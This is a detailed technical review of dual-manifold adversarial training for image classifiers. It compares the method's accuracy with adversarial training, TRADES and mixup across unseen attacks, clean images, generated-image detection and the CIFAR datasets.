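Over the other six attacks, mean accuracy is 36.5% for AT and 42.7% for DMAT. Part of this gain comes from DMAT's higher clean accuracy, which also helped it under PGD-50. Under fog, DMAT retains 41% of its clean accuracy and AT retains 27%. DMAT retains 66% under each of the L2, snow and Gabor attacks, while AT retains 57%, 63% and 69% respectively. DMAT's advantage against snow therefore comes mostly from its higher clean accuracy, and by this measure it is slightly worse than AT against Gabor noise.

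The Gabor gain of 1.2 points is also small enough to be due to the choice of test images. The fog and L2 gains are too large to be explained this way, but all three gains come from a single training run per method.

An attacker who can choose among the unseen attacks would do at least as well as with the JPEG attack alone, so DMAT's accuracy against such an attacker is at most 14.31% and AT's is at most 10.23%.

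### Which perturbation protects against which attack

In their supplement, Lin and colleagues weakened the training attack by reducing either the pixel bound $\epsilon$ from 4/255 to 2/255 or 1/255, or the latent bound $\eta$ from 0.02 to 0.01 or 0.005. The table shows the effect of the largest reduction of each bound.

| Attack | Default DMAT | ε reduced to 1/255 | η reduced to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
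| Fog | 31.78% | 29.20% | 22.40% |
| Snow | 51.19% | 35.35% | 46.17% |
| Elastic | 56.09% | 49.51% | 51.28% |
| Gabor | 51.61% | 24.35% | 50.00% |
| JPEG | 14.31% | 2.71% | 13.79% |
| L2 | 51.36% | 32.28% | 43.85% |

Weakening the pixel attack halved accuracy under Gabor noise and cut it by four-fifths under JPEG, but lowered it by less than three points under fog. Weakening the latent attack lowered accuracy by more than nine points under fog, but by less than two under Gabor noise and about half a point under JPEG. Accuracy under snow, elastic and L2 attacks depended on both bounds, with snow and L2 depending more on the pixel bound.

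This roughly fits the Gaussian model of Xiao and colleagues, in which pixel training mainly corrects rare, fine patterns and latent training also corrects broad ones. Fog changes brightness smoothly over large areas, while Gabor noise adds stripes that seldom occur in photographs. Kang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-100 independently support the fog result, since L2 training substantially improved robustness to every unseen attack they tested except fog.

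Adding some pixel training to latent training seems to help against fog, though the strength of the pixel attack matters little. OM-AT, which has no pixel attack, reached 22.39% under fog, while DMAT with a pixel bound of just 1/255 reached 29.20%. Against JPEG, AT, which has no latent attack, reached 10.23%. Adding even the weakest latent attack raised this to 13.79%, and a stronger one added almost nothing more. The JPEG gain may have little to do with the manifold, since the latent loss is close to an ordinary loss on clean images when $\eta$ is very small.

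Dividing the pixel bound by four and dividing the latent bound by four may weaken the attacks by different amounts, so the differences between attacks within each column are more informative than a comparison of the columns. Most of these differences are too large to be due to the choice of test images, though each setting was run only once.

Lin and colleagues didn't try bounds above the defaults. Accuracy under fog rose by 4.0 points when $\eta$ doubled from 0.005 to 0.01 and by 5.4 points when it doubled again to 0.02, so the benefit was not levelling off. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the gains from larger bounds must stop at some point. Results from Kang and colleagues suggest where this happens for the pixel bound. With ordinary L∞ training, mUAR rose from 30.7 to 42.3 as the bound increased from 1/255 to 4/255, stayed level at 8/255, and fell to 31.8 at 32/255. Robustness to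 L∞ attacks was much higher at 32/255 than at 4/255, so testing with only L∞ attacks would not have shown the decline.

### Comparison with TRADES

AT is a fairly weak baseline. TRADES resists PGD better, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked for strong baselines like it in the main paper. Lin and colleagues compared TRADES with a version that adds DMAT's latent attack. A year later, four of DMAT's five developers published new TRADES results on OM-ImageNet in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which presents a follow-up method.

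| Attack | DMAT | TRADES, 2020 | TRADES, 2021 | DMAT + TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-50 | 37.86% | 46.06% | 47.76% | 42.57% |
| OM-PGD-50 | 20.53% | 8.92% | 10.04% | 26.82% |
| Fog | 31.78% | 18.14% | 26.86% | 30.64% |
| Snow | 51.19% | 47.63% | 51.13% | 46.62% |
| Elastic | 56.09% | 53.32% | 55.57% | 56.38% |
| Gabor | 51.61% | 54.33% | 55.79% | 53.43% |
| JPEG | 14.31% | 14.06% | 10.28% | 23.62% |
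| L2 | 51.36% | 46.36% | 46.75% | 55.09% |

Compared with the 2020 TRADES network, the combined method gained 12.5 points under fog, 9.6 under JPEG and 8.7 under L2. It lost about one point each under snow and Gabor, and 3.5 points under PGD-50. The large fog and L2 gains resemble those of DMAT over AT, so they are less likely to be due to chance in a single training run.

Averaged over the six unseen attacks, plain DMAT leads AT by 6.2 points but the 2021 TRADES baseline by only 1.7. The TRADES network nearly matches DMAT on snow and elastic and beats it by four points on Gabor and ten on PGD-50. DMAT leads by four to five points on fog, JPEG and L2, and by much more under the latent attack.

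Lau and colleagues don't explain why their TRADES results differ from the earlier ones. Both papers describe the same architecture, number of epochs, $\beta$ and attack settings, yet accuracy in the later paper is 8.7 points higher under fog and 3.8 points lower under JPEG. If unreported details or chance can change the fog result that much, DMAT's 12-point gain over AT is less certain than the number of test images suggests. The 2021 paper doesn't confirm the gain, because its AT and DMAT figures are the same as those from 2020 and probably don't come from new runs.

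The combined method also has a higher average than the newer TRADES network, 44.3% against 41.1%. Most of the difference comes from the JPEG and L2 attacks, and the combined method does worse against snow, Gabor and PGD-50. It might also improve if it were retrained in the same way as the newer network.

### The later benchmark

The benchmark has changed a great deal since 2020. The later version of its paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), draws on research published as late as 2023. It describes 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Its main score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over eight attacks at medium strength: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, and four that the DMAT tests didn't include. Of those four, wood overlays rings like wood grain, glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars, kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and pixel lowers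 the apparent resolution block by block. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a human study to check that images altered at medium strength still show the same thing.

ResNet-50, the architecture that Lin and colleagues used, scores 1.6% on full ImageNet after ordinary training. L∞ training with a bound of 4/255 raises this to 7.9%, and L2 training with a bound of 5 raises it to 13.9%. Some larger networks do better without adversarial training. DINOv2, a large transformer that learned from images without labels, has the highest score in the main comparison, 27.7%. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 19.2%, although PGD with an L∞ bound of 4/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. A model can therefore have some resistance to unseen attacks without resisting small pixel changes, although the two are correlated across models.

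Kaufmann and colleagues cite DMAT as a defence meant to generalise to new attacks, but don't include it in their main comparison. The eight core attacks also leave out fog, the attack on which DMAT improved most over AT. On the four attacks whose earlier versions Lin and colleagues tested, DMAT's mean accuracy is 43.3%, compared with 39.3% for AT and 43.2% for the 2021 TRADES network. These figures give little reason to expect DMAT to beat TRADES on the newer benchmark.

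*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that the benchmark's ImageNet evaluation uses only eight of the attacks at three strengths, to save computation. It adds that there is little theory to predict when a defence will generalise to attacks not used in training. Researchers still use attacks of this family. For example, Dai and colleagues worked with snow, JPEG, elastic and pixel attacks in 2025.

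### Would any varied set of attacks do as well?

Because DMAT trains on two attacks and AT on one, a NeurIPS reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper asked whether the improvement is due to the manifold or "just to more diverse adversarial attacks seen at training time". The reviewer suggested replacing the latent attack with attacks under other norms, or with rotations and translations. Lin and colleagues didn't publish this comparison, so the evidence on this question comes from other experiments.

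Kang and colleagues found that training on L∞ and L2 attacks together was barely better than training on L2 attacks alone. L∞ training at 4/255 gave an mUAR of 42.3. Adding L2 attacks with a budget of 1,200 raised it to 46.9, but training on those L2 attacks alone gave 46.8. The best joint network scored 50.9 and the best L2 network 50.7, although joint training took twice the computation. This counts against the idea that any extra attack helps. Lin and colleagues compared DMAT only with L∞-trained networks, so some of DMAT's gain might also be available from switching to L2 training.

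Kang and colleagues trained networks jointly on L∞ and elastic attacks, which comes closest to the reviewer's suggestion of rotations and translations. They report results against those two attacks, but not against unseen ones. The best jointly trained network scored 65 against elastic attacks, while training on elastic attacks alone scored up to 91. Their joint training uses only the larger of the two attacks' losses, whereas DMAT adds both losses.

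Other results support the reviewer. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues tested an existing method that learns to generate noise for several norms, and reported that it raised UA2 from 21.4% for the best norm-trained network to 51.1%. The true gain may be much smaller, since they report scores of 41.5% and 45.8% elsewhere for norm-trained networks with the same architecture. Combining L∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which varies the training images without using an attack, raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%.

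The most direct evidence comes from OM-ImageNet, where Lau and colleagues tested interpolated adversarial training, which adds mixup to AT. Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two images, with the loss divided between their labels. The method uses no generator and no latent attack. It raised accuracy under fog from 19.76% to 27.07%, about three-fifths of DMAT's gain over AT, and achieved about three-quarters of DMAT's gain under JPEG. It gained only 1.3 points under L2, compared with 9.4 for DMAT, and only 2.2 points under the latent attack, compared with 13.3. Much of the improvement against fog therefore seems possible without the manifold, while the L2 improvement is harder to get this way.

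Lau and colleagues' own method jointly perturbs the latent code and the pixels of a blended image. Its accuracy was 32.7% under fog and 56.4% under L2 attacks, both higher than with interpolated adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD-50 was also 13 points higher, so latent perturbations can't explain all of the gains.

The experiments with $\eta$ partly answer the objection. Training used two attacks throughout, yet a larger latent bound improved accuracy under fog, L2, snow and elastic attacks, so the content of the second attack matters as well as its presence. Testing whether it has to be a latent attack would require replacing it with warps or colour shifts of similar strength, keeping the computation equal, and repeating the training several times.

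## What the training does to accuracy on unaltered images

Adversarial training (AT) usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Dual-manifold adversarial training (DMAT) had higher accuracy on such images than either AT or ordinary training on OM-ImageNet, but lower accuracy than both on CIFAR-10.

### Why resisting pixel attacks can lower clean accuracy

Some patterns in an image may help identify the object even though an attacker can easily reverse them. A robust classifier has to ignore these patterns, so it loses the accuracy they would have added. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a toy dataset on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

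An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each input has 101 values and belongs to class +1 or class −1. The first value equals the class in 95% of inputs. The other 100 values are random, with a standard deviation of 1, and are centred on 0.25 for class +1 and on −0.25 for class −1. Each of these 100 values predicts the class poorly on its own, but their sum has a mean of ±25 and a standard deviation of 10, so the sign of the sum gives the right class 99.4% of the time.

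An attacker who can change every value by 0.5 can centre all 100 weak values on the wrong class, which makes the sum wrong 99.4% of the time. The first value keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this value is 95% accurate with or without the attack. This robust classifier is 4.4 points less accurate than the sum on unaltered inputs.

A more complicated classifier faces the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. After the attack, an input of class +1 whose first value is correct looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose first value is wrong. Inputs with a wrong first value make up 5% of the unaltered data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of them. It therefore mislabels at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. Those make up 95% of attacked inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

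Stutz and colleagues objected that the attacker in the toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues changes the true label. They count an altered input as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one. In the example above, the first value gives odds of 19 to 1 for the original class, but the shifted values typically give odds of about 270,000 to 1 against it, so the altered input isn't an adversarial example under their definition.

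The objection is fair for the toy data but less convincing for photographs. If a change of 4/255 gives a bird the fine texture typical of trucks, people still see a bird. A classifier that has to withstand such changes must ignore that texture, even if it is useful on unaltered images. The toy argument doesn't establish how many useful but fragile patterns photographs contain.

TRADES starts from a way of dividing up the errors. A classifier fails on an image under attack either because it already mislabels the unaltered image or because it labels that image correctly and the attack changes its answer:

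$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{error added by the attack}.$$

Training uses the loss on unaltered images to reduce the clean error, and the penalty for changed predictions to reduce the error added by the attack. Increasing the penalty's weight $\beta$ can lower the robust error even if the clean error rises.

Stutz and colleagues attributed the usual loss of clean accuracy to pixel attacks pushing images off the manifold, so that the network has to learn to handle noise-like patterns in addition to the original task. This makes learning harder, but more data can compensate. In their experiments, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

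### On-manifold robustness as generalisation

Stutz and colleagues regarded misclassified on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary errors. They concluded that robustness to these examples is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images from the same source as the training data.

They tested this by training small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, averaging the results of five networks for each amount. For each network they measured the error rate on unaltered test images and the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after an attack. They ran the latent attack on 2,500 test images and the pixel attack, with a bound of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, on 1,000.

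With more training data, test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell together. This relationship was clear on synthetic letters and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the generator's adversarial examples were less like networks' errors on real images.

The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed as the test error fell, except for adversarially trained networks. More data therefore made a given type of network more accurate without making it less robust. Su and colleagues earlier reported a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on ImageNet, but they compared different architectures and training methods. The two findings are compatible because changing the architecture can affect robustness in ways that adding data does not.

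Latent training also reduced test error, especially with few training images. The benefit was large on the synthetic letters, even when a learned generator replaced the true manifold. It was smaller on EMNIST and diminished on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of face photographs, as the generators became less accurate.

Stutz and colleagues then replaced the generator with known transformations, searching for the most harmful combination of shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the image. Training on these images restored the benefit on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. This suggests that the poor generator, rather than latent training itself, had limited the benefit on clothing images.

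On-manifold robustness and generalisation do not always rise together, so the claim that they are essentially the same goes too far if it implies that they do. Test accuracy is an average over images, while accuracy under a latent attack depends on the worst image near each one. A network can do well on average and still misclassify some image close to almost every test image. On OM-ImageNet, for instance, the latent attack fools the ordinarily trained network on almost every image.

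In another example, the OM-AT network trained with five-step latent attacks was more robust to latent attacks than the one trained with single-step attacks, but less accurate on clean images (78.10% against 80.77%). The two networks were trained differently, so this doesn't contradict the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, which varied only the amount of data.

### Clean accuracy on OM-ImageNet

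The table gives clean accuracy on OM-ImageNet and, where Lin and colleagues reported it, on the original photographs. All the networks were trained on reconstructions. The last column shows how many percentage points PGD-50 adds to the error on OM-ImageNet.

| Training | OM-ImageNet | Original photographs | Error added by PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 67.21% | 74.72 |
| AT | 73.31% | 71.08% | 34.43 |
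| OM-AT, one step | 80.77% | 79.15% | 80.74 |
| OM-AT, five steps | 78.10% | 73.88% | 77.85 |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 74.72% | 40.10 |
| TRADES, 2020 | 69.88% | – | 23.82 |
| TRADES, 2021 | 72.34% | – | 24.58 |
| DMAT + TRADES | 73.17% | – | 30.60 |
| AT with mixup | 76.75% | – | 39.17 |

Dual-manifold adversarial training (DMAT) is 4.7 points more accurate on unaltered images than adversarial training (AT) and 3.2 points more accurate than ordinary training. DMAT's lead is too large to come from the choice of test images alone, but it is less certain that AT is worse than ordinary training, which it trails by 1.4 points.

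DMAT mislabels fewer unaltered images than the 2020 TRADES network (22.0% against 30.1%), but PGD-50 attacks change far more of DMAT's correct answers. DMAT is the better choice of the two if few attacks are expected, while TRADES is better if pixel attacks are common.

Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of the two attacks used in DMAT. Reducing the pixel bound $\epsilon$ from 4/255 to 2/255 raised clean accuracy from 77.96% to 79.29%, and a bound of 1/255 raised it to 79.84%. This is the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and pixel robustness. Reducing the latent bound $\eta$ from 0.02 to 0.01 instead lowered clean accuracy to 77.34%, and a bound of 0.005 lowered it to 76.24%.

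A stronger latent attack during training doesn't always improve accuracy on unaltered images. With on-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT), going from one attack step to five lowered this accuracy by 2.7 points. Raising the bound on latent perturbations above 0.02 might also lower it.

With the weakest latent attack ($\eta = 0.005$), DMAT is 2.9 points more accurate than AT, which is 63% of the full gain. At that strength, the latent loss is close to an ordinary loss on clean images, so adding clean images to AT might provide much of the same benefit without a generator.

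DMAT with $\epsilon$ at 1/255 has higher clean accuracy than five-step OM-AT, which has no pixel attack (79.84% against 78.10%). Some of this gain may come from the pixel loss, which at this small bound is close to an ordinary loss on clean images. Training AT and OM-AT with an added clean-image loss would show how much of DMAT's gain over each method comes from this effect.

Lau and colleagues found that mixup, again without a generator, raised AT's clean accuracy from 73.31% to 76.75%, about three-quarters of DMAT's gain. Their mixup training also included clean images, so mixup itself may not account for the whole gain.

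### The reversal on CIFAR-10

In the next table, the 2021 figures come from Lau and colleagues and the 2022 figures from Xiao and colleagues. "Both" means DMAT in the 2021 figures and joint pixel and latent training in the 2022 figures.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Pixel (AT) | Latent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | 94.69% | 84.15% | – | 82.77% |
| CIFAR-100, 2021 | 75.73% | 57.72% | – | 59.99% |
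| MNIST, 2022 | 98.82% | 98.73% | 98.63% | 98.45% |
| CIFAR-10, 2022 | 91.80% | 80.72% | 78.93% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-100, 2022 | 67.26% | 50.85% | 45.21% | 48.34% |

On CIFAR-10, adding latent attacks to pixel training lowered clean accuracy by about 1.4 points in both studies. Latent training alone raised accuracy on OM-ImageNet but lowered it by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 results conflict. DMAT was 2.3 points more accurate than AT in 2021, but joint training lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in 2022.

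Generator error is a likely cause of DMAT's accuracy losses relative to AT. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment, DMAT trained on a GAN's reconstructions and AT trained on the original photographs. Every network was tested on the originals, so only DMAT was tested on a different kind of image from those it trained on. On OM-ImageNet, every method trained on the same reconstructions, and DMAT remained more accurate than AT even when Lin and colleagues tested both on photographs.

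A comparison of two generators supports this explanation. Lau and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same combined pixel and latent attack, using a GAN for one and a normalizing flow, which has an exact inverse, for the other. Clean accuracy was 76.43% with the GAN and 82.75% with the flow. The paper describes this gain as about 10 points, but its published figures differ by only 6.3.

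The paper also reports that DMAT's accuracy on unaltered images was 86.49% with a flow as the generator, compared with 82.77% with the GAN. Its table labels the higher-scoring version as DMAT combined with the paper's joint-space attack, so the attack may have changed along with the generator. If the gain does come from the generator, a more accurate one puts DMAT 2.3 points ahead of AT, though still 8.2 points behind ordinary training.

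Generator error therefore can't explain the whole reversal. The datasets also differ in how much the pixel attack reduces clean accuracy. Switching from ordinary training to AT lowered it by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 in 2021, but by only 1.4 on OM-ImageNet. Latent training would have to recover far more on CIFAR-10 for DMAT to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

Part of the reason is that the pixel bound was larger on CIFAR-10 (8/255) than on OM-ImageNet (4/255). When Lau and colleagues raised AT's bound on CIFAR-10 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 84.15% to 68.91%, and at 32/255 it was 37.11%.

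The ordinary network on OM-ImageNet may also be a weak baseline. It reached 74.72% accuracy with ten classes, whereas Kang and colleagues' ordinary network reached 86.7% on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Lin and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, compared with 120 for the 2021 CIFAR-10 networks and 200 for ordinary training in 2022. Longer training might raise the ordinary network's accuracy more than DMAT's, which already uses two altered versions of each image in every epoch.

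Single-step OM-AT trains on one altered version of each image and has the highest clean accuracy of all, so the doubled number of images isn't the only source of the gain. Detail lost in the reconstructions could also limit ordinary training. Lin and colleagues did not report results for a network trained on the original photographs, so their results don't show whether DMAT would beat ordinary training on real images.

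The effect of the latent bound is harder to isolate. Xiao and colleagues used a bound of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, five times the one used on OM-ImageNet, but in a different latent space. A smaller bound would produce smaller changes, but it would not restore the detail lost in their generator's blurry reconstructions.

The results for joint training also suggest that blur in the reconstructions lowers clean accuracy. On both CIFAR datasets, joint training had higher clean accuracy than latent training alone. Half of the attacked images in joint training were photographs with small pixel changes, which kept their fine detail. On OM-ImageNet, where both kinds of training use the same reconstructions, adding the pixel attack to five-step latent training barely changed clean accuracy.

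### Latent perturbation as data augmentation

Data augmentation exposes a network to more variation by training it on altered copies of images. A latent perturbation can change an object's shape or colour in a plausible way, so training on perturbed images may improve accuracy for the same reason that training on rotated or cropped images does. If so, random latent changes should also help, even without a search for the most harmful ones.

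Lau and colleagues compared several forms of augmentation on CIFAR-10. None of the methods in the table uses pixel attacks. GLOW is a normalizing flow.

| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% |
| Latent attacks through a VAE-GAN | 94.2% |
| Mixup | 95.9% |
| Cutout, which masks part of the image | 96.0% |
| Random latent changes through GLOW | 96.3% |
| Latent attacks through GLOW | 96.6% |
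| Latent attacks through GLOW, with mixup | 96.9% |

Random changes account for 1.1 of the 1.4 percentage points of clean accuracy gained by training on latent attacks through GLOW. Searching for harmful changes adds the other 0.3 points, or about 30 of the 10,000 test images. This supports the augmentation explanation and suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on making the classifier robust.

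The 96.9% figure comes from a version of Lau and colleagues' joint-space method without its pixel attack. That version also uses mixup and a different norm for the latent bound, so its gain can't be attributed to latent training alone. The 96.6% result is better evidence of the effect of latent training because it doesn't use mixup.

The VAE-GAN result also fits the generator-error explanation. Training on latent attacks lowered accuracy by one point with this approximate generator and raised it with GLOW. The methods may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the generator's effect as well as the GAN and flow experiment does.

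The same augmentation effect may occur on OM-ImageNet. Lin and colleagues list a step size of 0.005 and a bound of 0.02 for the single-step latent attack. If the attack starts at a random point within that bound, as their multi-step attack does, the random change averages 0.01 per coordinate, twice the size of the adversarial step. The network with the highest clean accuracy would then have trained on latent changes that were mostly random. Lin and colleagues don't mention random cropping or flipping in the paper or its supplement, so latent changes may have been the only augmentation.

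Xiao and colleagues found a related effect without a generator. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 attacks that could change images only along the 100 directions in which the training images vary most. Its clean accuracy was 96.17%, the highest for any subspace they tried. Training on attacks along low-variance directions didn't give higher clean accuracy than ordinary training.

The proposed explanation for this effect on accuracy is that the altered images add useful variety but also make the training data less like the test data. The benefit is larger than the harm when images are changed along high-variance directions, and smaller when they are changed along low-variance directions.

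Dual-manifold training raises accuracy on unaltered images by 4.0 points over the figure printed for ordinary training. The paper probably swapped that figure with the one for adversarial training, in which case the gain is only 0.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of training only matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

### Detecting generated images

Reconstruction error disappears if the images to be classified come from the generator. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, used latent training for detectors that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. Everything the generator produces is AI-generated, so changing the latent code cannot alter the true label.

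Their attack starts from the random noise that Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. It keeps the text prompt fixed and changes the noise for up to 100 steps, until the detector labels the picture a photograph. They made 6,000 such pictures, six for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, and continued training the detectors on them with the label "generated".

Zhou and colleagues wanted detectors to recognise images from generators that weren't used in training. They tested on eight sets, each pairing photographs with the output of one generator. The main detector used CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and text. Its average accuracy was 79.20% before latent training and 94.63% afterwards. On images from the generator used in training, accuracy rose from 95.89% to 97.52%.

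The same kind of detector, trained on pixel attacks for comparison, had an average accuracy between 81.76% and 83.49%. The original detector trained only a final layer on top of CLIP, while the improved one also adjusted the network through LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The comparison matters because this added flexibility could explain some of the improvement over the original, but both the latent and pixel versions had it.

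Latent training can reduce a detector's accuracy on images from the generator that produced its training data, even when there is no reconstruction error. A ResNet-50 detector's accuracy on these images fell from 99.30% to 84.11%, although its average accuracy rose from 70.18% to 74.13%. Retraining all of CLIP's weights lowered accuracy on these images from 95.89% to 89.70%.

Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary detectors learn shortcuts that are tied to the random noise and don't carry over to other generators. These shortcuts, like the useful but fragile patterns in the toy example, could still help on the training generator, so a detector that doesn't use them may be less accurate there. This is a plausible explanation for the ResNet-50 result.

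They also attacked three CLIP detectors again after training. The latent attack succeeded on 75% of prompts against the original detector, 57% against a version with a retrained final layer, and 25% against the LoRA version. Their average accuracies on the eight sets were 79.20%, 84.07% and 94.63%, respectively. The detectors that resisted the attack better were also more accurate, which agrees with the link Stutz and colleagues drew between latent robustness and generalisation, though three detectors are too few to establish a general rule.

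Even the best detector remained unreliable on Chameleon, a collection of images found in the wild. It recognised 90.17% of the photographs but only 33.93% of the generated images, for an overall accuracy of 66.05%.

### DMAT's trade-off compared with stronger models

Bunzel's comparison of robust classifiers up to 2024 is a harder benchmark for DMAT. The rows below show DMAT alongside the models with the highest robust accuracy in that comparison.

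| Model | Test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in Bunzel's comparison | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| DMAT | CIFAR-10 | 82.77% | 34.08% | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| Best in Bunzel's comparison | ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| DMAT | OM-ImageNet | 77.96% | 37.86% | PGD-50, 4/255 |

The CIFAR-10 rows use the same attack and bound, and DMAT is 10.8 points lower in clean accuracy and 41.2 points lower in robust accuracy. Much of the gap comes from other parts of the training or from the network, since AT with the same 18-layer network reached only 84.15% clean accuracy and 44.71% robust accuracy. DMAT still does worse than AT on both measures.

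The ImageNet figures aren't directly comparable with DMAT's, but most of the differences in test setup favour DMAT. OM-ImageNet has ten broad classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, and PGD-50 is a weaker test than AutoAttack. Even so, the best ImageNet model has slightly higher clean accuracy and much higher robust accuracy. Adding latent attacks to the training of one of these stronger models and measuring both accuracies again could show whether the attacks still help.

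## What happens when the generator does not reproduce the images exactly

DMAT had an exact latent code for every image in OM-ImageNet. A GAN can only approximate ordinary photographs, so latent training omits the detail lost in the approximation. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch by running their OM-ImageNet networks on the original photographs. Lau and colleagues later applied the method to CIFAR-10 and proposed a generator that reconstructs images exactly.

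### The photographs behind OM-ImageNet

All the networks below were trained only on reconstructions, so photographs were a new kind of image for them. OM-AT is the network trained on five-step latent attacks.

| Attack on photographs | AT | OM-AT | DMAT | DMAT minus AT | Same difference on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-50 | 37.32% | 0.35% | 34.63% | −2.69 | −1.02 |
| Fog | 23.28% | 32.34% | 36.25% | +12.97 | +12.02 |
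| Snow | 45.88% | 36.66% | 50.56% | +4.68 | +4.80 |
| Elastic | 46.72% | 46.50% | 54.14% | +7.42 | +5.77 |
| Gabor | 46.17% | 7.25% | 45.39% | −0.78 | +1.18 |
| JPEG | 9.00% | 0.52% | 13.29% | +4.29 | +4.08 |
| L2 | 39.72% | 8.38% | 48.42% | +8.70 | +9.38 |

The table leaves out L1 because the published L1 figures were probably copied from those for OM-ImageNet. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked Lin and colleagues to add the L1 attack, so they probably added the column during revision.

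Averaged over the six unseen attacks, DMAT leads AT by 6.2 points on photographs, the same lead as on reconstructions. Another reviewer thought DMAT's advantage on photographs was "much less clear", but the published averages don't support this. The submitted version may have had different numbers.

Robustness to pixel-space attacks carried over less well. Under PGD-50, moving from reconstructions to photographs lowered DMAT's accuracy by 3.2 points and AT's by 1.6. DMAT's gap behind AT grew from one point to 2.7. The choice of test images could easily explain the original gap, but it less easily explains the larger one.

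Fog did less damage to photographs than to reconstructions. The OM-AT network's accuracy was ten points higher on photographs, and DMAT's was 4.5 points higher. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. Fog varies smoothly, so a photograph's fine detail may stay visible through it, but this is a guess.

Both methods used the same training images, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But someone who wants to classify photographs can run AT on the photographs themselves, whereas DMAT as published needs images with known codes. One reviewer therefore said DMAT should be compared with AT trained on the whole original training set, and doubted that DMAT would do better. Lin and colleagues didn't publish that comparison. Another reviewer asked whether errors in the learned manifold could explain the drops in performance. One way to find out would be to sort the training photographs by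 reconstruction error and train separate networks on the best and worst reconstructed ones.

### DMAT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The CIFAR-10 experiment comes closer to the comparison the reviewer wanted, because DMAT trained on reconstructions while AT trained on the original images. Lau and colleagues made the reconstructions with SNGAN instead of StyleGAN because they wanted a low-dimensional code for such small images. They also compared DMAT with AT on CIFAR-100.

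| Attack | AT, CIFAR-10 | DMAT, CIFAR-10 | AT, CIFAR-100 | DMAT, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 49.85% | 45.01% | 25.62% | 22.49% |
| AutoAttack | 44.71% | 34.08% | 22.08% | 19.34% |
| Elastic | 45.16% | 56.72% | 28.37% | 28.25% |
| JPEG | 26.71% | 38.42% | 15.37% | 12.56% |
| L2 | 18.75% | 28.60% | 10.45% | 8.71% |

On CIFAR-10, DMAT scored 4.8 points lower than AT under PGD-20 and 10.6 points lower under AutoAttack, but 10 to 12 points higher under each unseen attack. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than AT under all five attacks, although the two were nearly equal under the elastic attack. DMAT's main advantage, better resistance to unseen attacks, therefore appeared on only one of the two datasets.

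Inexact reconstructions can explain the loss of pixel robustness. DMAT's pixel attack searches a norm ball around each reconstruction, and this ball extends at most an L2 distance of 1.74 from its centre. The autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used had an average L2 error of 7.88 on CIFAR-10 images. If SNGAN's errors are of similar size, the ball around a reconstruction doesn't touch the ball around the original photograph, so the classifier gets no direct training on the pixel changes that an attacker would make to a real image.

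Lau and colleagues attributed this loss to inexact reconstruction and, to their surprise, attributed the gains against unseen attacks to it as well. Those gains are easier to judge if we know why DMAT does much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD.

### AutoAttack

PGD can miss adversarial examples inside the norm ball. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of these failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

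The problem with the loss is that its gradient depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The probability of the correct class is 84%, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the probability of the correct class now rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then stays where it started, so the classifier looks robust even though it is as easy to fool as before.

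Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

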